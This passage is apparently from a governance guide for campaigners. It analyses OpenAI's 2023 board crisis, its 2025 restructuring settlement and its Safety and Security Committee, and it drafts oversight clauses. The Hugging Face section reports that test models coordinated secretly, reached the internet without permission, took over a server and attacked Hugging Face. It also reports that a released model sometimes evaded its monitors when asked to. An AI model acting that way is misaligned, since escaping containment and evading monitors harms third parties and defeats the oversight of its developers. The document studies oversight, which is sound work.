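McCauley had believed that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. But she said in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026) that it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust their chief executive. After they dismissed Altman, they heard that he and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The board had not given staff a detailed account of its own.

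### Did the structure fail, or did the board?

One reading of these events is that formal control gives a board no real power when staff and capital can leave. An AI company's value lies mostly in its researchers, models and access to computing power. The researchers could resign, and Microsoft supplied the computers and had rights to use much of the technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position would not simply disappear if OpenAI collapsed. The directors could therefore keep legal control only of a company that was rapidly losing its value. A better press release would not have changed this, and employees with a share sale pending had a strong reason to discount it.

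The opposing reading is that the directors lost because they were badly prepared. They had no committed successor, had not tested their evidence and gave almost no reasons. They also had not secured the support of Murati or Nadella, who both had great influence over what happened next. If Murati had told the staff on Friday that the complaints were partly hers, and the board had published three documented examples, many employees might have waited to hear more. A few days of hesitation would have mattered, because the letter was powerful largely because nearly all the employees signed it.

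However, more preparation would have risked warning Altman. Sutskever kept his document from him because he feared that Altman would make the discussions "disappear". If the board had called Nadella, Altman might have found out within the hour, and a fair hearing would have given him time to rally the staff. WilmerHale's criticisms are reasonable for an ordinary board and chief executive, but if OpenAI's board had acted on all of them, it might have lost to Altman before it voted.

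Even so, the directors could have done most of the missing work without alerting Altman. They could have hired an investigator, obtained a successor's firm agreement and drafted a statement of reasons. Poor preparation therefore explains much of the defeat, particularly its speed. It is less clear that good preparation would have brought victory, because Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have been there on Monday morning. The board seems to have had some practical power and to have wasted most of it.

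The case is also extreme. Firing a popular founder unites the staff against a board in a way that delaying a model may not, and some employees would probably welcome a delay if they shared the concern behind it. The episode is therefore weaker evidence against a committee that can stop a release than against a board whose main power is to fire the chief executive. It does suggest that an oversight body should have smaller powers as well, because directors who can only take drastic action will tend to wait until relations have already broken down.

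### What to write into a demand

Several terms would have helped OpenAI's old board, and a demand for any governance body should include them.

The body needs independent lawyers, chosen by its members and paid by the company. The old board had advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed, but it still acted without a full inquiry. Good counsel would have tested the evidence in confidence and told the directors how much of it they could safely publish. The demand should also require the body to give written reasons for any major decision within a few days, which forces its members to work out their explanation before they act.

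Its members should also be able to question any employee in private, without asking or telling the chief executive. A hotline is useful, but it only brings in what employees choose to report. Such interviews would have let OpenAI's directors check Murati's account with her colleagues and get some idea of how the staff felt about Altman.

A succession plan should name at least two people who have agreed in writing to take over at short notice. The body should review the plan every year, so that updating it does not signal an imminent dismissal. No candidate should be the main witness against the person they would replace.

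The hardest term to win concerns the company's partners, because they have to sign it too. Major investors and suppliers of computing power should promise not to use their position to reverse the body's decisions. A draft might read:

> The company will sign or renew a major investment or computing contract only if the other party agrees to keep supplying it on existing terms for 12 months after the body removes a chief executive or halts a model. The other party must also agree not to make its support depend on reversing that decision, and not to offer jobs to the company's staff as a group.

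The promise to keep supplying the company is easier to enforce than the part on hiring, which needs careful legal advice. California strongly protects employees' freedom to change jobs, and US antitrust law restricts agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers. The draft therefore covers only offers to the staff as a group. Google could still recruit people one at a time, but that is slower and far less frightening to a board than 700 people leaving together for a company that already has the computers they need.

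Pending share sales need their own term. Ideally, buyers would agree not to withdraw merely because the body had used its powers, though they may want a lower price in return. At the least, the company should tell the body when a sale is due, so its members can decide whether to act before or after employees are paid.

Campaigners can expect to win the lawyers, the access and the succession plan from the company alone, since it gives up little by granting them. They can realistically win the terms for partners only while the company is negotiating a new investment or computing contract, so they have to make this demand before the company signs.

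## Asking for a nonprofit to keep control: OpenAI's restructuring

A year after the board crisis, OpenAI's need for new investment gave campaigners an opening of this kind. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have blocked the plan, and campaigners spent much of the next ten months trying to persuade them to.

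### Nonprofit control and the profit cap in 2019

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The nonprofit kept control through a wholly owned company that managed the business directly. This gave the nonprofit's board much more power than a right to choose directors, because the board could decide whether the business should launch a product or sign a contract.

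Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the business's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first. OpenAI (2019) said this held even if they lost their entire stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI also capped its investors' profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and never published them. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post collecting what is publicly known, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then. It also cites press reports from 2023 that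 the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in less than four years and grows sixfold in ten, so the limit was less strict than the phrase "capped-profit company" suggests.

OpenAI also reserved for the nonprofit the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that nonprofit control, the profit cap and the reservation of AGI kept the company focused on its mission.

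### Why OpenAI wanted to end it

Nineteen months later OpenAI described the same structure as an obstacle. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 its competitors were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI (2024) said that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the nonprofit's board could not directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Under its plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation and control its own operations. The nonprofit would get shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

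Investors had also set OpenAI a deadline. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, they could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company did not free itself from nonprofit control in time.

OpenAI had a reasonable case that the profit cap put investors off, but its case against nonprofit control was much weaker. Removing the cap would meet the investors' objection, and a charity can still appoint the directors of a company with ordinary shares. Campaigners noticed this early, and OpenAI never really explained why nonprofit control had to end too.

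### What the campaigners asked for

The campaigners all opposed the plan but wanted different things. On 9 April 2025, about 60 Californian nonprofits and labor groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, filed a petition with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), they wanted him to take legal action to make OpenAI account for its charitable assets before going further with the plan.

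The coalition's main concern was OpenAI's charitable assets. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, it called for OpenAI to transfer their full market value to independent nonprofits. The foundation's chief executive put that value at over $300 billion, roughly investors' valuation of the whole company at the time. The precedent, as LAist reported, was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that had to endow independent charities after it became a for-profit business in the 1990s.

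Two days after the petition, twelve former OpenAI employees sought to file their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The brief defended nonprofit control and supported Musk in opposing OpenAI's effort to have the case dismissed.

On 17 April a separate coalition of experts and former employees asked both attorneys general, in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. More than 30 people signed, and Goldman (2025) counted nine former OpenAI employees among them. Another signatory was Oliver Hart, the economist who had worked out why it matters who holds the residual right of control.

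The letter's signatories mainly argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a charity with a specific purpose cannot simply swap it for other good works. The signatories compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund something else. They also rejected OpenAI's appeal to competition, because they thought the nonprofit's duty to humanity was the main reason to prefer OpenAI to its competitors.

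Not For Private Gain called for OpenAI to keep a duty to put its mission above profit, enforceable by the attorneys general. It also called for OpenAI to keep the profit cap, the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit and the promise to help a rival. Because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them, it asked for the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision.

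A charity that sells control at full price becomes richer but loses its say over how the company builds AI, so campaigners who care mainly about safety should ask for control rather than money. The petition probably still helped them, because a buyout looks much less attractive to a company if the state might put the price at $300 billion.

### The retreat of May 2025

On 5 May, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business, which would still become a PBC. OpenAI (2025) said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

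OpenAI did not give in to demands to keep the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. This argument is strange because strong competition makes it less likely that any investor will earn enough to reach a cap, so keeping one should have cost investors less than before.

Investors accepted the new plan. Altman said that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion while the nonprofit still appointed every director. Campaigners can cite these figures when another company claims that investors will never accept a governance body. However, OpenAI was unusually popular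 with investors and had offered them uncapped profits in return.

The announcement left open what "control" meant. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general again to explain why the nonprofit might have very little control. Even if the nonprofit chose every director of the PBC, Delaware law would by default require those directors to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. It was not clear that the nonprofit could fire directors for putting profit first, and even if it could, their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same decision. The attorneys general can supervise only the decisions a charity is entitled to make, so a weak nonprofit would also mean weak public oversight.

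The coalition asked that the PBC's certificate of incorporation put the mission above all other interests. It also asked that the nonprofit have at least the powers it had under the old agreement, including the power to fire directors and executives, or else that there be an outside system of enforcement as strong as the attorneys general's. This letter is a better model for a demand than the more famous April letter, because a lawyer could have copied its terms almost directly into a charter.

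### The settlement of October 2025

In late October, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to the restructuring. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. In return for their agreement, OpenAI made 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. One was a promise to keep its headquarters in California, which safety campaigners had never asked for.

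The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC through special shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. Without this last rule, the company could outvote the Foundation by creating a new class of stock.

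The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can shareholders with enough votes. The coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the company's charter lets two-thirds of the shareholder vote remove a director, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote, removing a director it supported would take about 90% of the other votes. This protection weakens as new shares dilute the Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain later estimated that the March 2026 investment might have cut the stake to about 22%, in which case 86% of the other votes would be enough.

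The most important concession concerns the directors' duties. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter now requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary PBC law would require them to balance the two. The nonprofit's safety committee, which can halt a release, works under the same rule as the directors. The rule matters because a company can easily claim a mission, and Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity.

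However, the rule covers only safety and security, and OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it thinks those include. The rule surely covers how to contain a dangerous model during testing. It probably doesn't cover lobbying against a safety law, an omission that Not For Private Gain regretted. A company under pressure will be tempted to call a hard decision commercial so that the rule doesn't apply.

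The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would value OpenAI at very roughly $5 trillion, up from $500 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the charity a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. This seems right, although the 26% stake alone would give it much the same incentive.

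OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation with free staff and resources, including access to unreleased research and models, and cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. It must also publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. This is more than Delaware requires of a PBC, but the company writes the report itself, and the requirement to demonstrate progress does not oblige it to disclose failures.

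Finally, OpenAI Group adopted the OpenAI Charter, including its promise to stop competing with a rival and help it under certain conditions. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions, but it may prove to be one of the weaker ones because OpenAI did not write the promise into its certificate of incorporation.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the company had made several changes after its discussions with the attorneys general and that OpenAI and the public were better off for them. The Californian charities were much less happy. OpenAI had transferred nothing to an independent charity, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told reporters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

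### What the public gave up

The profit cap disappeared completely. How much this cost the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Let V be everything OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and let C be the amount at which all investors and employees would have reached their caps. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small stake in the old business, it would have received V − C under the cap. It now receives 26% of V. The cap would have been better for it when

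V − C > 0.26 × V, or V > 1.35 × C

Suppose C is $2 trillion. (This number is invented, because OpenAI never disclosed the caps.) If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit gets $260 billion under the new terms and would have got nothing under the cap. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion but would have got $8 trillion. The nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements if the total is about $2.7 trillion. At high payouts, the warrant would narrow the difference, as would caps that rose by 20% a year. Further dilution of the 26% would widen it.

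The charity is therefore richer if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but poorer if AGI makes OpenAI wealthier than any company in history. OpenAI had designed the cap for the second case. Altman said in 2019 that a company with AGI might capture an almost unlimited share of future wealth, and that this was "not okay for one group of investors to have".

The California memorandum contains no term on the cap. Bonta relied instead on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. Financial fairness is a normal test for the sale of a charity's assets, but a poor one for a rule about who should own the proceeds of AGI.

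The nonprofit also lost its exclusive right to govern AGI, which Microsoft's license now covers. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", though it recognized that the old promise would have been hard to combine with a stock-market listing. Except on safety and security, the nonprofit no longer manages the business, and the business's directors can put shareholders' interests ahead of the mission when weighing the two.

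### One year later

OpenAI kept the promises that were easiest to check. It had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to Stokel-Walker, he also attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, said OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", since the other nine directors sit on both boards.

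Its record on staff is much worse. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they worked on grants and general operations. In September, Not For Private Gain found no sign of oversight staff, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the business "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit does not need to do, but his description is still worrying because the nonprofit is supposed to supervise the business's safety decisions.

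Oversight staff may exist without a public announcement, and the agreement on resources is secret, so outsiders cannot tell what the Foundation has asked for. But its board could have had its own team at the company's expense if it had wanted one, so the most likely explanation is that it has not asked.

The annual report, for which the memorandum sets no date, should have cleared up some of this. Not For Private Gain counted from the restructuring and expected the first report around the end of October 2026. It asked for specifics, including what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, how much money and staff the nonprofit has for oversight, and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to help a rival. OpenAI had published nothing by September, and no report has come to light since, though it may only be late.

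Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's latest tax filing, released in November 2025, left out the word "safely", which had been in every earlier one. This is a bad sign but probably not a breach of the memorandum, which protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, found that the company was complying with that term.

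The duty to consider only the mission is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see what directors had in mind. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Bonta, the California Attorney General, has since sued both the Foundation and the business. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. If he is right, either the directors did not know about these decisions or the new duty did not change them.

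Campaigners could avoid several of these problems by replacing words like "reasonable" with numbers and dates. A demand might read:

> The company will pay for at least [ten] full-time staff whom the nonprofit's board hires and can dismiss, and whose only job is to oversee the company. By [date] each year, the nonprofit will publish its own report on the company's conduct, including decisions that set back the mission. Both duties continue after any stock-market listing.

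A company that can raise $122 billion in one round can easily afford ten salaries, so a refusal would probably have little to do with cost.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to list its shares in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which lasts as long as it keeps its Class N shares. Anthropic's listing in November showed that investors will buy shares in a company even when a trust elects most of its board.

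The danger is that OpenAI might weaken the Foundation's rights before listing its shares. Its bankers may argue that the shares would sell for more if the Foundation had fewer rights. The Foundation's board would have to consent to any such change, but nearly all its directors also sit on the board of the company that would receive the money. Issuing new shares would also shrink the Foundation's stake further and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Campaigners should press for that confirmation before OpenAI publishes its prospectus, since investors will resist changes to the terms on which they bought shares.

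### Was it a victory?

The table compares the three versions of OpenAI's structure, largely following Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it directly | Only that of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can remove them; approves safety and security decisions |
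| Mission comes before profit | Always | No; directors balance them | On safety and security only |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, according to press reports, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
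| Promise to stop and help a rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the certificate of incorporation |

This was a big victory compared with the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have become a rich foundation with no say over OpenAI's models. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protections than the earlier proposals, though she doubted that directors who sit on both boards could ignore the potential profits.

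It is harder to say how much the campaigners contributed to the victory. Jennings opened her review six months before the April letters, and Bonta was also investigating by then. The Californian coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, describes itself in a press release from the Economic Security Project as one of the driving forces behind his investigation. OpenAI retreated 18 days after Not For Private Gain's first letter, but the timing is weak evidence that the letter was the cause. The terms that the attorneys general secured in October are better evidence of the campaigners' influence, because they included limited versions of two things the coalition had requested in May: a charter that put the mission first and a power to fire directors. The attorneys general might still have thought of both without help.

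The settlement clearly left the nonprofit with less formal power than the 2019 structure had given it. But the board that held all those earlier powers in 2023 could not keep Altman out of his job for a week. Some of the Foundation's narrower powers are easier to use, because it can hold back a model without dismissing anyone and can point to terms that two attorneys general negotiated. For safety decisions alone, the new structure could be stronger in practice than the old one. That would require the Foundation to hire people who can tell it when to intervene, and a year after the settlement there was no public sign that it had.

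## Asking for a safety committee that can stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a handful of part-time directors, has the power to hold back a model. It is the obvious committee for campaigners at other companies to copy, because its chair has testified in court that it delayed models. But the public knows far more about the committee's powers than about how it uses them, and in July 2026 OpenAI had a serious accident of a kind that power over releases does not cover.

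### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, when the company had just begun training its next major model. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), but it could not make decisions itself. Six of its nine original members worked for OpenAI, including Altman and the heads of security and safety systems, so these members were largely reviewing their own work.

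The review ended in September 2024, when OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of four directors, without Altman. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new, unified safety framework. The framework of May 2026 gives the SSC a weaker right, because it only requires OpenAI to present material revisions to the committee.

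Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the restructuring agreements of October 2025 mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General refers to a board resolution of September 2024 for the details, and OpenAI has never published that resolution. But the memorandum does include the main power, which is that the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI writes those thresholds itself, so without this last provision, managers whose model had passed their own tests could argue that the committee had no grounds to object.

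The agreements also made it harder to take away the committee's power without the California attorney general knowing. The nonprofit must notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority. He also receives the contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety decisions, and any material amendment to it.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's staff test a new model and pass the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone acting for him, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker explained that the SSC can intervene in that decision. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and Kolter has referred in testimony to a "final review" of models.

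It is less clear what happens if the committee says nothing. If it only has a right to intervene, the release goes ahead, and management gains by briefing it late or telling it little. If the business needs its approval, the release can't go ahead until the committee gives it. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, described the SSC as having the final say on releases. The contract's term "approval right" suggests the same. However, the memorandum calls the right "effective" and "consistent with current practice", which could also describe an informal custom of going ahead when nobody objects.

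The committee depends on management for information at almost every stage. Employees choose and run the tests, the Safety Advisory Group writes the assessment, and company leaders give the briefing. Kolter has the right to attend the business's board meetings and receive the information its directors get, but this only lets him learn what management has told the board.

The SSC's second source of information is OpenAI's safety and security teams, whose representatives it meets regularly. The head of safety systems announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, and that year OpenAI also reportedly moved the preparedness team's work into the teams that build the models. The case for this move, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. That may be right for the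 engineers, but the committee no longer has one team whose job is to tell it how dangerous a model is overall.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They deny breaking the company's rules, though this is only their side of the story. The committee should worry about that fear even if OpenAI was right to fire them, because frightened employees will tell the committee less.

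### What Kolter told the court

In November 2025 Kolter refused to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he testified, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

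This is good evidence that the committee does something. Because of it, even Not For Private Gain, a persistent critic of OpenAI, rated the company as compliant with this part of the agreements. But the evidence is thin, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or what the company changed in the meantime. Kolter could have been describing a two-month delay to OpenAI's most important product or a two-day delay to a minor one. He also had no reason to play down the committee's work, since OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

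The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them to give up much. OpenAI's board learned in 2023 that a formal power can fail the first time someone uses it against determined opposition, and there is no public sign that the SSC has faced such opposition.

The informal delays may be the more useful part of the testimony for people drafting a demand. According to Kolter, questions delayed models more often than formal requests did. If a company cannot launch until a committee finishes its review, a committee with the right to ask for more data can also delay the launch. This right is much easier to use than a veto because it doesn't require accusing anyone of recklessness.

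### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during tests of hacking ability, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The SSC's best-known power, to halt a release, therefore did not apply. Any authority the committee had over these tests would have come from its vaguer task of overseeing safety practices in "model development".

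The table shows who handled each stage. The dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which notices |
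| 27 June | A security alert leads investigators to the tests | On-call staff, who advise that there is no need to stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs a server that the models had taken over, then resumes testing | Security staff and the leaders in charge of incident response |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and tells the public | Security staff, then the company's leaders |
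| By 24 July | OpenAI is reviewing the incident | Outside advisers, "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" |

The quotation in the last row is from a company statement in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The leaders in charge of the response in early July could not have fully briefed the committee, because they did not understand that the models had been cooperating through an improvised message board. The information had stopped several levels below the committee, and even a more energetic chair might not have found it.

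Still, the SSC could have asked a simpler question months earlier: do OpenAI's automated monitors cover its most dangerous experiments? The monitors read the models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but OpenAI was not running them on these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. The question is about safety practices, and a part-time director could have thought of it without knowing anything about the messages.

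Little is known about what the committee did afterwards. OpenAI published its findings about five weeks after disclosing the attack, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior separately. OpenAI isolated the prototype, paused some training and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its account of these changes didn't mention the committee, which may have demanded all of them or heard about them later. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by early September, according to Сизов.

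The committee soon faced its next big decision. On 3 September, six weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It might have been reasonable either to approve such a model or to ask for another month. Two days before the release, OpenAI had announced that it considered the safeguards sufficient. Neither that announcement nor the overview mentions the SSC, so the public does not know whether the committee set conditions or how long it had to study the evidence.

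Later that month OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A strong safety committee might lead to such a decision, but so might a cautious chief executive, so we can learn little about the SSC from it unless the committee helped make it.

### What outsiders do not know

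OpenAI has not explained what "safety and security" means. Kolter interprets the term broadly, telling O'Brien that the committee's concerns included cyberattacks, biological weapons, theft of the models and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. It is less clear whether the term covers decisions that are also commercial or political. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

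The agreements only partly define "safety and security issue." Not For Private Gain's *November update* pointed out that the attorneys general count everything committee members do in that role as such an issue. The members must therefore always put the mission first, but this definition doesn't specify which decisions the company has to bring to them.

It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop training or internal use. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety practices "across all of OpenAI", and the memorandum explicitly mentions development. But a company lawyer could argue that the words "up to and including halting the release" set a limit, and that stopping a training run goes beyond it. The broader reading seems better, since the contract is supposed to give the committee approval over the business's actions on safety in development as well as deployment,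 but nobody has tested it in public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safeguards between research, internal deployment and external deployment. A committee with clear authority only over external deployment would lack clear authority at the stage where the Hugging Face attack began.

The committee's staff and budget are also unknown. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the committee had any staff.

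### Is the committee working?

The committee's defenders can argue that an effective committee produces little public evidence of its work. If managers know that Kolter will ask for certain data, they will collect it in advance and postpone launches they cannot justify. Confidentiality lets employees be frank and lets the chief executive accept a delay without being humiliated. If the committee fought him in public every few months, he would soon try to get rid of it. On this view, two formal requests, many informal delays and no pushback are roughly what a successful committee should produce.

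The critics' best evidence is the speed of events in the summer. On-call staff made the crucial decision of 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns. Directors with other jobs cannot take part in decisions made this quickly. If they have no staff to read the logs and must rely on the company's own account, they can't easily check the decisions afterwards either.

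The committee's defenders mostly discuss releases, while its critics mostly discuss testing. A release is a planned event with a file of evidence, and a few capable part-time directors can judge it if the file was prepared honestly and they have enough time. Testing and training never stop, so a committee can only set rules for them and have someone check that staff follow the rules. Kolter's testimony is moderate evidence that the SSC does the work of judging releases. There is no comparable evidence that it supervises testing and training, and the events of May to July suggest that nobody senior was doing so adequately.

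Christiano (2026), a member of the SSC, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard the SSC deserves some credit for the delays, but outsiders have been able to verify very little else.

### Wording for a demand

A campaigner who copied OpenAI's terms would also copy their gaps, which the clauses below try to close. These clauses should go into a contract or founding document, for the same reason as the earlier drafts.

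> The company will not release a model that is materially more capable than its existing products until the committee consents in writing. The committee may refuse even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. If the committee does not reply, the company may not release the model.

This stops management from getting a release past the committee by briefing it the night before launch. Companies will reasonably want a time limit. One compromise is to give the committee 14 days to reply, starting when it confirms it has the information it needs.

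The committee's powers cover training, testing, internal use and release. If the company and the committee disagree about whether a decision concerns safety or security, the committee decides.

The clause lists the stages because of the Hugging Face incident. The rest of it stops the company from avoiding review by calling a decision commercial. A committee could abuse this by claiming authority over everything, but part-time directors are more likely to take on too little.

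> The company will send the committee each internal safety assessment at the same time as it goes to the chief executive, with any dissenting opinions attached.

Without this clause, the committee may see only a summary written by people who have already decided to go ahead with the release. Agreeing to it would take the company almost no effort, so a refusal would reveal something about its intentions.

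> The company will tell every committee member within 72 hours if a model gains access that nobody gave it or gets around a control meant to contain it. This applies whether or not staff consider the event serious.

Under this clause, the SSC would have heard by 30 June what on-call staff found on 27 June, eleven days before the models broke into Hugging Face. The trigger has to be something staff can observe, because a duty to report "serious" incidents fails when people misjudge how serious an incident is.

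> The company will pay for a full-time safety officer whom only the committee can appoint or dismiss. The officer may stop any training, test or internal use for up to seven days while the committee considers what to do.

This deals with the problem that directors have other jobs. The officer would need a small staff and direct access to the monitoring systems to use the power in practice. Seven days is long enough to call a meeting, and a mistaken pause of that length would not ruin a project, which should make the officer less afraid to order one.

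> After an event it must report to the committee, the company will not resume the affected work until the committee or its safety officer agrees.

Notice alone would have been too slow in July. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its models had taken over an internal server, and it resumed testing on 7 July. A company using its full 72 hours could have told the committee the day after the restart. Managers will probably resist this clause more than any other because it lets an outsider control the pace of research. But OpenAI now has its own rules on who may approve a restart, and a company that accepts that restarts need approval only has to decide whether the approver should work for the chief executive.

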